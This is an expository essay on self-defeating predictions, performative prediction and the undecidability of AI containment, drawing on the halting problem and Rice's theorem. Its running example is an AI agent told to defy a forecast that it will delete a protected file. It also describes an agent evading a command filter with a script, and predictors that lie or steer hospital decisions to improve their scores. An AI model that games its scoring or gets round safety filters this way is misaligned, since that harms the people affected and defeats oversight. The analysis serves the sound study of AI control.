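### Knowing what will happen

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) defends the causal view with a simpler case. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, each contain $100 if a reliable predictor forecast that you would take Lefty, and $10 if it forecast that you would take Righty. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. Gallow asks you to imagine watching a friend pay $80 for it when you can see $100 in each box. The friend could have taken Righty for free and received the same $100. Gallow thinks the appeal of Lefty comes from confusing control over your evidence with control over the world.

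Looking into the boxes shows something odd about the payment, but it doesn't settle the argument. Friends who pay $80 for Lefty typically go home with $20, and those who take Righty for free typically go home with $10.

Gallow is more convincing about people who already know something about the outcome. He imagines an oracle whose statements about the future are usually right because the future events cause them. A pauper who must go into battle tomorrow has a 90% chance of survival if he spends his savings on armour and 10% if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. This doesn't justify keeping his money, because he has learned only that he will survive, not that he will survive *whatever he does*. If he buys the armour and lives, the armour very probably saved him.

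The causal theory itself gives a strange answer here. Gallow assigns a value of 100 to the pauper's life and 10 to his savings. If c is the pauper's own probability that he will buy the armour, the causal values are

buying: 90 + 10c

not buying: 110 − 90c

Buying is better if c is above 20% and worse if it is below. This is because if he is going to leave without armour, the oracle's words imply that he will survive without it, so buying it would be a waste. Gallow thinks that rational advice should not depend on such a guess, and that the pauper ought to buy the armour either way.

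### The forecast from the agent's own standpoint

The pauper's c is a forecast of his own choice, made while he is still choosing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a forecast makes sense at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person who is deliberating cannot assign probabilities to the options or, in Levi's phrase, that deliberation crowds out prediction. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains the appeal of this view with the example of deciding whether to get up. If you judge that you will probably stay in bed, that is hardly a reason to stay there. If you treat it as a reason to get up and it persuades you, you lose that reason because you are no longer likely to stay in bed.

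White accepts that such a forecast is useless for the choice in hand, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can make one. James Joyce and Alan Hájek think that people can. According to the philosopher Amanda Askell in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Joyce holds that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. Decision theorists can avoid the fallacy without banning the probabilities, because these cancel out when one calculates how good each option is. However, they do not cancel out in the pauper's case on Gallow's version of the causal theory.

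Askell's more everyday exception is people who enjoy doing the opposite of what others expect. They can sensibly take a forecast into account when deciding, because it affects how much they will enjoy the act. She concludes that deliberation may at least limit prediction, though her main argument relies on telling the agent the forecast.

Deliberating about a choice can also give you evidence against a forecast of it. Gallow supposes that you may take either $1 or $100, and the oracle has told you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. As you notice yourself leaning towards it, you gain evidence that the oracle was mistaken or that you misremember what she told you, so in this case it would be wrong to hold the forecast constant while you decide.

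Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, turns to cases without such a conflict. She separates the question of *whether you will* do something from the question of *whether to* do it. You might expect to lose a match because your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose it to save your strength. You expect to lose in both cases, but your opponent's skill is evidence that you will lose, while saving your strength is a reason to lose. Evidence that you will do something, however strong, does not amount to a decision to do it.

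You can still keep the evidence in mind while you decide. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are sure too. You still have to decide, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to see them. As you come to see them that way, you will probably become more confident that she was right. Her forecast is evidence about your choice throughout, but it never prevents you from choosing.

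Hieronymi's explanation is that people confuse an outcome that is certain with one that their decisions cannot affect. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% risk of a terminal illness and nothing you do can change that risk, the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. It may be quite certain that you will marry your partner, even though that depends entirely on your decision. Only the genetic condition calls for resignation. This seems right, and the pauper misses this point if he saves his money because the oracle has told him that he will live.

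Forecasts of later choices are easier to defend, since they can be reasons for what you do now. White suggests that someone who expects to be cruel to her mother on the phone may do better not to call, even though she could call and be kind. He adds a restriction, which Hieronymi discusses through White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later. If Pierre tells the secret now to become popular, he is using his weakness as an excuse. But the same forecast may justify telling it now to someone who can do little harm with it, if he does so because he would otherwise blurt it out where it would ruin his friend.

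## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor does not reveal its prediction until you have chosen. If it told you first, you could make it wrong by choosing the other option, however good its record was. Askell's contrarians, who enjoy doing the opposite of what others expect, would do so every time. A very simple machine can also do the opposite of any prediction it is given, so even the best predictor anyone has imagined could not correctly tell the machine what it will do.

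That predictor is the intellect Laplace described in an 1814 essay on probability. It knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one moment, and can analyse all this information. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) quotes Laplace in translation: "for such an intellect nothing would be uncertain".

### The lamp

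Suppose a lamp has two buttons, ON and OFF. At 11:59 a predictor must press one to announce whether the lamp will be on at noon. The wires are crossed, so the OFF button switches the lamp on and the ON button switches it off. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. Let P be the announcement and A the state of the lamp at noon, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off".

1. The wiring makes A = 1 − P.
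2. The announcement is true only if P = A.
3. So a true announcement needs P = 1 − P, which gives P = 1/2.
4. There is no button for 1/2. If the predictor presses OFF, the lamp is on at noon, and if it presses ON, the lamp is off.

None of these steps depends on what the predictor knows, so Laplace's intellect would do no better with the buttons than a child. The steps don't depend on chance either, because the lamp is deterministic and each button has exactly one result.

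*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) adds a rule that a predictor that finds no answer announces "off" by default. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the lamp will be on at noon. But the predictor can't announce this, because pressing ON would switch the lamp off.

An AI agent could behave like the lamp. Suppose the project's notes contain a forecast of whether the agent will delete the protected file, and the agent has instructions to do the opposite. If the agent follows its instructions, the forecast will be wrong.

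### Predicting from outside and from inside

Laplace's intellect seems unable to make a prediction that determinism should make possible. Rummens and Cuypers resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of predictability. A universe has external predictability if an observer outside it could calculate everything that happens in it. It has embedded predictability if some part of it, such as a person or a computer, could do the same. They argue that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability.

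They argue by counting equations. Let U be the state of the universe at the start. In a deterministic universe, U determines both the announcement P and the lamp's state A, so P = g(U) and A = h(U) for some functions g and h. An outside observer makes a separate forecast, P*, and needs P* = A. That makes three equations for three unknowns, and the observer can always satisfy the third by setting P* to the value of A. A predictor inside the universe needs P = A, which makes three equations for only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine P and A, so the forecast is wrong if g(U) and h(U) differ.

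Astronomers can usually ignore the effect of a forecast on its outcome. Their computers exert a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but it is far too weak to make a forecast of the planet's position wrong. Sometimes, though, the outcome A depends noticeably on the forecast P. Then A = f(P) for some function f, and a correct forecast has to satisfy P = f(P).

This equation has no solution for the lamp. A device that does whatever it is told has f(P) = P for every P, so every announcement comes true. Ismael gives simpler examples. If you ask a machine which answer it is about to display, whatever it displays is correct. If you ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

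### What a sealed forecast escapes

An engineer in the next room who sees the predictor press OFF can write "the lamp will be on", seal it in an envelope and be right. This works even though she is in the same universe as the lamp, because nothing connects her envelope to it. Similarly, a developer can correctly forecast that a contrarian agent will delete a file, as long as the forecast stays out of the agent's instructions, its notes and any data later used to train it.

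Keeping a prediction secret does not always prevent the subject from defying it, because the subject may infer it from the predictor's actions. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may prove him wrong by driving more carefully. An AI agent that finds a file newly write-protected could likewise infer that somebody expected it to delete the file.

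Scriven was more interested in a contrarian who works out the forecast for himself. This person has all the predictor's data and enough time and computing power to draw every conclusion from them. If the data imply that he will choose the third option, he finds this out and chooses another. So the data cannot yield a correct forecast, even a secret one. Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not". He concluded that some human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, and that determinism therefore cannot mean that everything is predictable in principle.

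In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson say that Scriven's argument relies on the unstated premise that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does.

Suppose the contrarian can carry out a million steps before he has to choose. A predictor who simulates him needs more than that, say two million. The contrarian can't retrace two million steps with only one million, so he never learns the forecast, and it can be right. With three million steps he can defeat this predictor, but a predictor with more steps can forecast him again. Even if every predictor can be defeated by some contrarian, every contrarian may still be forecast by some predictor. Scriven needed a single contrarian whom no predictor could forecast. He could get one by allowing the contrarian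 unlimited calculation, but Lewis and Richardson show that this contrarian and an equally unlimited predictor would both have to calculate for ever, unless the hidden premise is true.

Their reply works only for forecasts the contrarian doesn't hear. If it hears the forecast, it can do the opposite without calculating anything. A developer with more computing power than her agent can therefore hope to predict what it will do only if she keeps her forecasts from it.

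Scriven also considered the reply that a contrarian is predictable because he always does the opposite of what the predictor says. If he has only two options, anyone who has heard the prediction can tell which he will choose, but if he has 100, they can rule out only one. However, a contrarian with two options cannot prove both predictors wrong if one tells him "on" and another tells him "off".

### Is there anything left to explain?

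Laplace's intellect knows everything relevant and calculates without error, so it may still be unclear what goes wrong when somebody puts it in front of the lamp.

Ismael answers that no part of the universe can know enough to be Laplace's intellect. In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines what happens next, because something not on the list could always interfere. The predictor would also have to know that its list was complete, which no amount of observation can establish. In special relativity, the state of the lamp at noon can depend on anything from which light could reach it by noon. Light travels about 18 million kilometres in a minute, so influences that had not yet reached the predictor at 11:59 can still reach the lamp by noon.

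This is a good reason to deny that determinism guarantees an all-knowing predictor inside the universe, but it doesn't explain the lamp well, because the lamp makes the prediction false even when nothing arrives from space. Dorst makes a similar point in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. A predictor that cannot know the complete state of the universe might still guess it correctly. If it then applied the right laws without error, its announcement should be true, yet the lamp would make it false. A limit on knowledge doesn't explain why a correct guess has to fail as well.

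Dorst's proposed explanation relies on the view, named after David Hume, that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than make it happen. The predictor's announcement and the lamp's response are part of what the laws summarise, so the predictor cannot have had the right laws when it made a false announcement. Dorst admits that this works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

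Victor Gijsbers turned to computer science instead in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021). According to Dorst, Gijsbers thinks the lamp's similarity to the halting problem is relevant to the solution. The halting problem is Alan Turing's question of whether one program can tell if any other will ever stop. Syrakos objects in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) that Turing's result concerns programs that may run for ever, while a counterpredictive device acts at a known time.

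Syrakos holds that the paradox has no bearing on determinism. In his example, a row of dominoes is falling, and a forecaster must place a heavy block in one of two slots to announce whether the last domino will fall. A block in the "it will fall" slot props the domino up, while a block in the other slot leaves it free to fall. A correct forecast would require the domino to fall while propped up or stay standing while free to fall, which nobody expects determinism to make possible.

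The same goes for a computer that simulates the whole room, including itself, and then moves the block. The simulation runs smoothly until the computer's own arm has to move. The next step depends on which slot the arm will move the block to, and that depends on the result the simulation hasn't reached yet. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the domino will stand, and vice versa, so it can loop forever.

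This also seems to deal with Dorst's lucky guesser. The guesser may have the right facts and laws, but any calculation of what the lamp will do needs the announcement as an input, and the announcement is supposed to be the calculation's result. So the calculation fails, and we don't need to revise the laws of nature.

Doing the opposite of what is predicted does not make the lamp free. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom.

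### Announcing a probability

A forecaster who may announce a probability, which the buttons did not allow, can announce 1/2, the solution to step 3. Scriven thought that a contrarian could falsify probabilities just as easily. If the forecast is that he will choose from the first half of his options r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This strategy fails when r is 50, because the two percentages are then equal.

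Suppose the project's notes give a probability p that the agent will delete the protected file, and let f(p) be the probability that it does so after reading this forecast. The forecast remains correct after the agent reads it if f(p) = p. Such a value of p is a fixed point of f.

Three agents each see a forecast p, the probability that they will delete a file, and then delete it with probability f(p). The sharp contrarian deletes the file if p is below 50% and keeps it otherwise. The mild contrarian follows f(p) = 1 − p. The conformist follows f(p) = p²(3 − 2p), which exaggerates the forecast's departure from 50%.

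| Forecast in the notes | Sharp contrarian deletes | Mild contrarian deletes | Conformist deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 89.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The sharp contrarian has no fixed point. Its probability of deleting the file is always either 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be correct, but it deletes the file when the forecast is 0% and keeps it when the forecast is 100%.

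The mild contrarian has one fixed point, at 50%. A forecaster who always announces 50% will be perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score will be 0.25. She can't do better with any other forecast, because announcing p gives an expected score of (1 − p)³ + p³, which is lowest at p = 0.5. So the best forecast she can announce for this agent doesn't help the owner decide whether to make a backup.

For the conformist, the equation p = p²(3 − 2p) holds at p = 0. For any other p, dividing by p gives 2p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p = 0.5 or p = 1. So 0%, 50% and 100% are all correct forecasts of the same agent in the same repository. The file survives if the forecaster writes 0% and is gone if she writes 100%. Her choice helps to settle the outcome only because the agent reads the forecast, so a sealed forecast would have no effect on the file.

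The middle fixed point is also unstable. If she starts at 60% and keeps replacing her forecast with the rate it produced, she gets about 65%, then 72%, then 80%, and eventually approaches 100%. If she starts at 40%, her forecasts fall towards 0% instead.

### When a correct announcement exists

The sharp contrarian has no fixed point because its behaviour jumps at 50%. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and at most 0 at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. On a graph, an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

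In 1954, social scientists used this idea to answer the claim that public forecasts about people are self-defeating. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani applied it to economic forecasts, such as published price forecasts that buyers and sellers react to, and Herbert Simon applied it to election polls. After seeing a poll, some voters may back the leader and others the underdog, but if the final vote responds continuously to the published figure, at least one figure would prove correct if published.

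The result shows only that a correct figure exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know f, and she gets only one try at an election. It is easier to learn f for an AI agent, because a developer can put different forecasts in the notes of many identical copies of the repository and count the deletions.

The continuity assumption can also fail, as it does for any agent or institution that acts only when a forecast passes some threshold. Because an agent reads its forecast as text, the forecaster may be limited to whole percentages and may have to give a forecast that is only approximately right. If f never changes faster than the forecast itself, the whole percentage nearest to a fixed point will be wrong by at most one percentage point.

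### Performative prediction

Machine learning engineers run into the same problem when they train a predictor on past data, put it to use, and retrain it on what happens next. A prediction that affects its own outcome is called a performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, according to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). Crime forecasts, for example, influence where police patrol, which in turn influences crime.

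Hudson's main example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients might have a 90% risk of dying without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor outputs 90%, they receive the care and their risk falls to 20%. If engineers retrain it on those results and it outputs 20%, the patients lose the care and their risk returns to 90%. f has no fixed point because it jumps at the threshold, and ordinary retraining moves the prediction back and forth across 70%.

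A worse problem can arise when a predictor takes its own influence into account, because it may get its best score from a forecast that leaves patients to die. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best forecast here is exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected score is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. Any forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which reduces the risk to 20%, but the expected score is then at least (0.7 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41.

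If a forecast affects its own outcome, the Brier score rewards both honesty and pushing the outcome towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson points out that a predictor could steer outcomes in this way without anyone intending it, if a model has learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or if competition between companies favours predictors that happen to influence outcomes.

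The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, the risk with the extra care and the risk without it, and then decide. This removes the circularity, because each forecast takes the decision as given, but the predictor can now improve its score by lying. If it honestly forecasts a 20% risk with the care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the predictor's expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely says the risk with the care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody will catch the lie, because no patient received the extra care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision-maker always takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth.

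### Letting predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others, which makes the scoring zero-sum. If there are two predictors and both are honest, each has a Brier score of 0.16 when the hospital gives the care and 0.09 when it withholds it. The difference between their scores is zero in both cases, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option.

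The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the simplest version of Hudson's scheme, it takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor. Suppose both predictors say that 95% will die with the care. Either can do better by switching to the true figure, 20%. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest predictor scores 0.16 while the other scores (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16 = 0.72. Excessive optimism also fails. If a predictor claims that only 10% will die without the care, the hospital withholds it, 90% die, and the predictor scores much worse than an honest rival.

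Hudson proves that, under a zero-sum scoring rule, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. So developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption slightly, in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Predictors trained without the competition learned to steer. They became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and her results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and her results kept improving. Predictors that had already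 learned to steer unlearned it faster when he trained them against slightly different versions of themselves than when he only removed the reward for steering.

Competition between predictors has limits even if they behave perfectly. Their forecasts have to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant she would enjoy, a predictor can still influence what she orders there. Competition also changes only the predictors' incentives, not f. If the agent itself reads the forecasts and does the opposite, two honest predictors will fail just as one did, and the owner will have to keep the forecasts out of the agent's notes.

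## A program that judges all other programs

Keeping a forecast out of an agent's notes doesn't help if the agent can compute the forecast itself. A program can do this by containing a copy of the predictor, running it on itself and then doing the opposite of the prediction. Logicians used this idea to prove that no program can correctly judge all other programs, and in 2021 a much-publicised paper applied the proof to dangerous AI. A regulator therefore can't have one tool that reads any agent's code and correctly reports whether the agent will ever do harm, but a developer who only wants to know about her own agent is in a better position.

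### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers stops, while one whose only instruction is "go back to the start" never does. Other programs are harder to classify. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not such a sum. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so nobody knows whether this program ever stops.

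The halting problem is to find a procedure that determines, in finite time, whether any given program stops on any given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof, which assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. The proof relies on programs being text, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own code.

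1. Suppose a program called Halts takes any program p and any input x, and always gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program p as its input. It first runs Halts to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own text.
3. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
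4. Now run Contrary on its own text.
5. If Halts gives the answer "stops" for this case, Contrary runs for ever. If Halts gives the answer "runs for ever", Contrary stops. The answer is wrong either way.
6. So Halts is not always right, which contradicts step 1. Since Halts could have been any program, no program solves the halting problem.

Contrary works like the lamp with crossed wires, but sealing the forecast in an envelope doesn't stop Contrary from defying it, because Contrary computes the forecast for itself. Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden premise that both sides can finish their calculations. Here that premise is explicit in step 1, and the proof shows that it is false.

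Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which is usually credited with the proof, never mentions halting, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He did prove that no procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem and closer to what a repository owner wants to know. Stephen Kleene published the argument about a machine applied to itself in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

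### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly, in a finite time, for every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that a question that depends only on what a program computes is undecidable if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. His theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can settle by counting.

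The proof shows that a procedure for answering any such question could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program doubles every number it receives. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a new program that takes a number n, runs p on x, discards the result, and then outputs 2n. If p stops on x, the new program doubles every number. If p runs for ever, the new program outputs nothing. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether p stops on x, which no procedure can do for every p and x.

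The same argument works for any property besides doubling, as long as a program that never outputs anything lacks it. If a silent program has the property, we use a program without the property as the second part and reverse the answers.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) lists questions about AI to which the theorem applies, including whether an agent ever takes a disallowed action. So no tool can make correct exclusion forecasts for every possible agent.

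### The argument about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made a similar argument about a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They wanted to know whether a procedure could work out, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D would harm people. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that always gives the right answer.
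2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this part can do no damage. If T stops, HaltHarm carries out an action that certainly harms people.
3. HaltHarm then harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it never gets to the harmful action.
4. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops on I. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

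This proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must work for all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the superintelligence's program must be able to run any other program and contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

The conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption, because a system that can run programs whose behaviour nobody can predict may not be running one. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and its owner can still know what it will do with the program she has installed.

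Their definition of containment is also very demanding. A containment procedure has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. An owner willing to block some harmless actions could use a much less demanding procedure. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, warns in Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a checking program might never finish, and that nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat. But the owner could set a deadline and refuse to run any program the check had not cleared by then. This would block some useful programs but keep her safe from harmful ones, provided the check never clears a harmful one by mistake.

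In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that any finite rulebook whose approvals a machine can check will either fail to approve some safe programs or approve some unsafe ones.

### What the argument leaves open

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied a month after publication, because many press reports had presented the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about a procedure for all programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and engineers have formally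 verified even an operating system.

For a single program and a single input, there is always a procedure that answers the halting question correctly. One procedure always outputs "stops", another always outputs "runs for ever", and one of the two is right. Finding out which one can take anything from a moment to centuries of mathematics.

The busy beaver puzzle, which Alfonseca and colleagues used, shows how such work can succeed. A busy beaver is the machine that does the most before it stops, among very simple abstract computers with a given number of internal states. A 2016 preprint of their paper reported that about 40 five-state machines were believed to run for ever but had not been proved to. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved it for one of the two hardest. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues,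 2025) completed the proof that the five-state machine that runs longest before stopping takes 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine that starts with an empty memory ever stops by running it for that many steps, because if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. No general procedure finds the corresponding number for every number of states, so each further case needs its own proof.

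CSER's second objection was that developers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This has become less convincing because coding agents spend their time writing and running programs. But CSER also observed that a system would choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task, which is still true of a coding agent tidying a repository. More importantly in practice, the reply ends by conceding that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to foresee its consequences.

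The theorems also don't rule out answers that are only probably right. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* reports that, in one standard model of a computer, a fast procedure solves the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The procedure works because the model's memory is a tape with an edge, and almost every randomly chosen program runs off the edge. Programs that people write for a purpose don't behave like that, so we can learn little about agents from this result. But it does show that a question can be undecidable even though a procedure answers it correctly in nearly every case. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such questions "almost decidable".

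Forecasting how often an agent will do something doesn't require a procedure that works for every program. If an owner runs an agent 100 times on copies of her repository and it deletes the file in 20 of those runs, neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's gives her a reason to distrust an estimate of about 20% for further runs.

### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept the theorems and recommend building AI systems to which they don't apply. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. In principle, somebody could run the network on every one and check each output against a rule that defines acceptable behaviour. Whether the network ever breaks the rule is therefore decidable.

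The problem returns with agents, because an agent's loop may never end. Limiting the number of calls to the model solves this, just as developers already limit the number of tokens in a language model's answer.

A guarantee that covers all inputs requires a limit on their length as well as on the running time. Imagine a program that receives a number n, runs some other program p for n steps, and deletes a file if p has stopped by then. It finishes for every n, but whether it ever deletes the file depends on whether p ever stops, and no procedure can answer that question for every p.

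Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, in which a second program checks every output before it takes effect and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour. They admit that defining what is acceptable is the hard part. For example, a filter might refuse every command that names the protected file, but the agent could still write a script that deletes the file without naming it. The filter would then have to predict what the script does, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A write-protected disk avoids this because it blocks the deletion when a script attempts it.

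### Decidable but unaffordable

Checking every input is rarely possible. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers should aim for systems with around 2^80 cases to check rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 cases, or about 1.2 × 10^24, would take a million machines 38 years if each checked a billion cases a second. A memory of one million bits, which is smaller than most photo files, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens has more than 10^480 possible versions.

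A particular system may allow a cleverer method than trying every case, but a general method can reduce the computation only so far. Suppose every program must finish within a million steps, and a judge always predicts the results correctly in half a million. A contrarian program could run this judge on itself, do the opposite of what it predicts and still finish in time, so the judge would be wrong. A judge that is always right must therefore take close to the full million steps on some programs. Running an exact copy of an agent to predict it, as the engineer did, takes about as much computation.

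*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) argues that limits of this kind defeat Melo and colleagues' proposal. It makes the strong assumptions that the AI can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction, and that the method for checking it must be fast, approve every safe system, and never approve an unsafe one.

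He then considers finite systems. He agrees that an exhaustive search will settle whether one fixed system is safe, but he shows that the hardest cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. The preprint also claims that any method must take at least exponential time, which doesn't follow from the assumption it states.

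For all finite systems together, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can tell, for every statement in standard logic, whether the statement is true of every finite structure. The proof describes a program's run as a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A finite table that ends with the program stopping exists only if the program stops. Anyone can check a given table, but the tables have no maximum size, so a search that finds nothing never ends.

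The second result is less of a problem for Melo and colleagues than Gumbau Mezquita suggests. If a developer sets a maximum size for the memory, the number of configurations is finite and the question becomes decidable again, although answering it would take an impractical amount of computation. He would reply that a system that rewrites itself may not stay within any configuration that somebody has checked. That is a good reason to repeat the check after every change, and to doubt a certificate meant to cover future versions. He accepts that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will fail.

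### Processes without a shortcut

Some calculations have shortcuts. To add the numbers from 1 to 1,000, we can multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result instead of doing 999 additions. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes have no such shortcut, and called them computationally irreducible. To know the state of such a process after a million steps, we have to carry out all million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave irreducibly, and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable.

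Wolfram studied this with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these elementary rules. Here are three of them:

| Pattern of three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
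|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A run of 1s loses one cell at each end in every step, so a run of 3,001 has 1,001 left after 1,000 steps. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, which makes it irreducible.

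In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to predict such automata without following every cell. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler description of how the blocks change. For Rule 146, they used blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all its cells were 1. These blocks follow Rule 128 exactly, with one step of Rule 128 for every three steps of Rule 146.

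The table shows why. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Those five can arise only from seven, and the seven only from nine, which is three full blocks. So a forecaster can predict the exact length of a long run of 1s after 1,000 steps, even without being able to predict the cells around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a description in terms of blocks for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed with the other 16, and did not know whether this was because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason. Not all of the 240 are easy to predict, though. For example, Rule 105 becomes Rule 150, which is about as complex.

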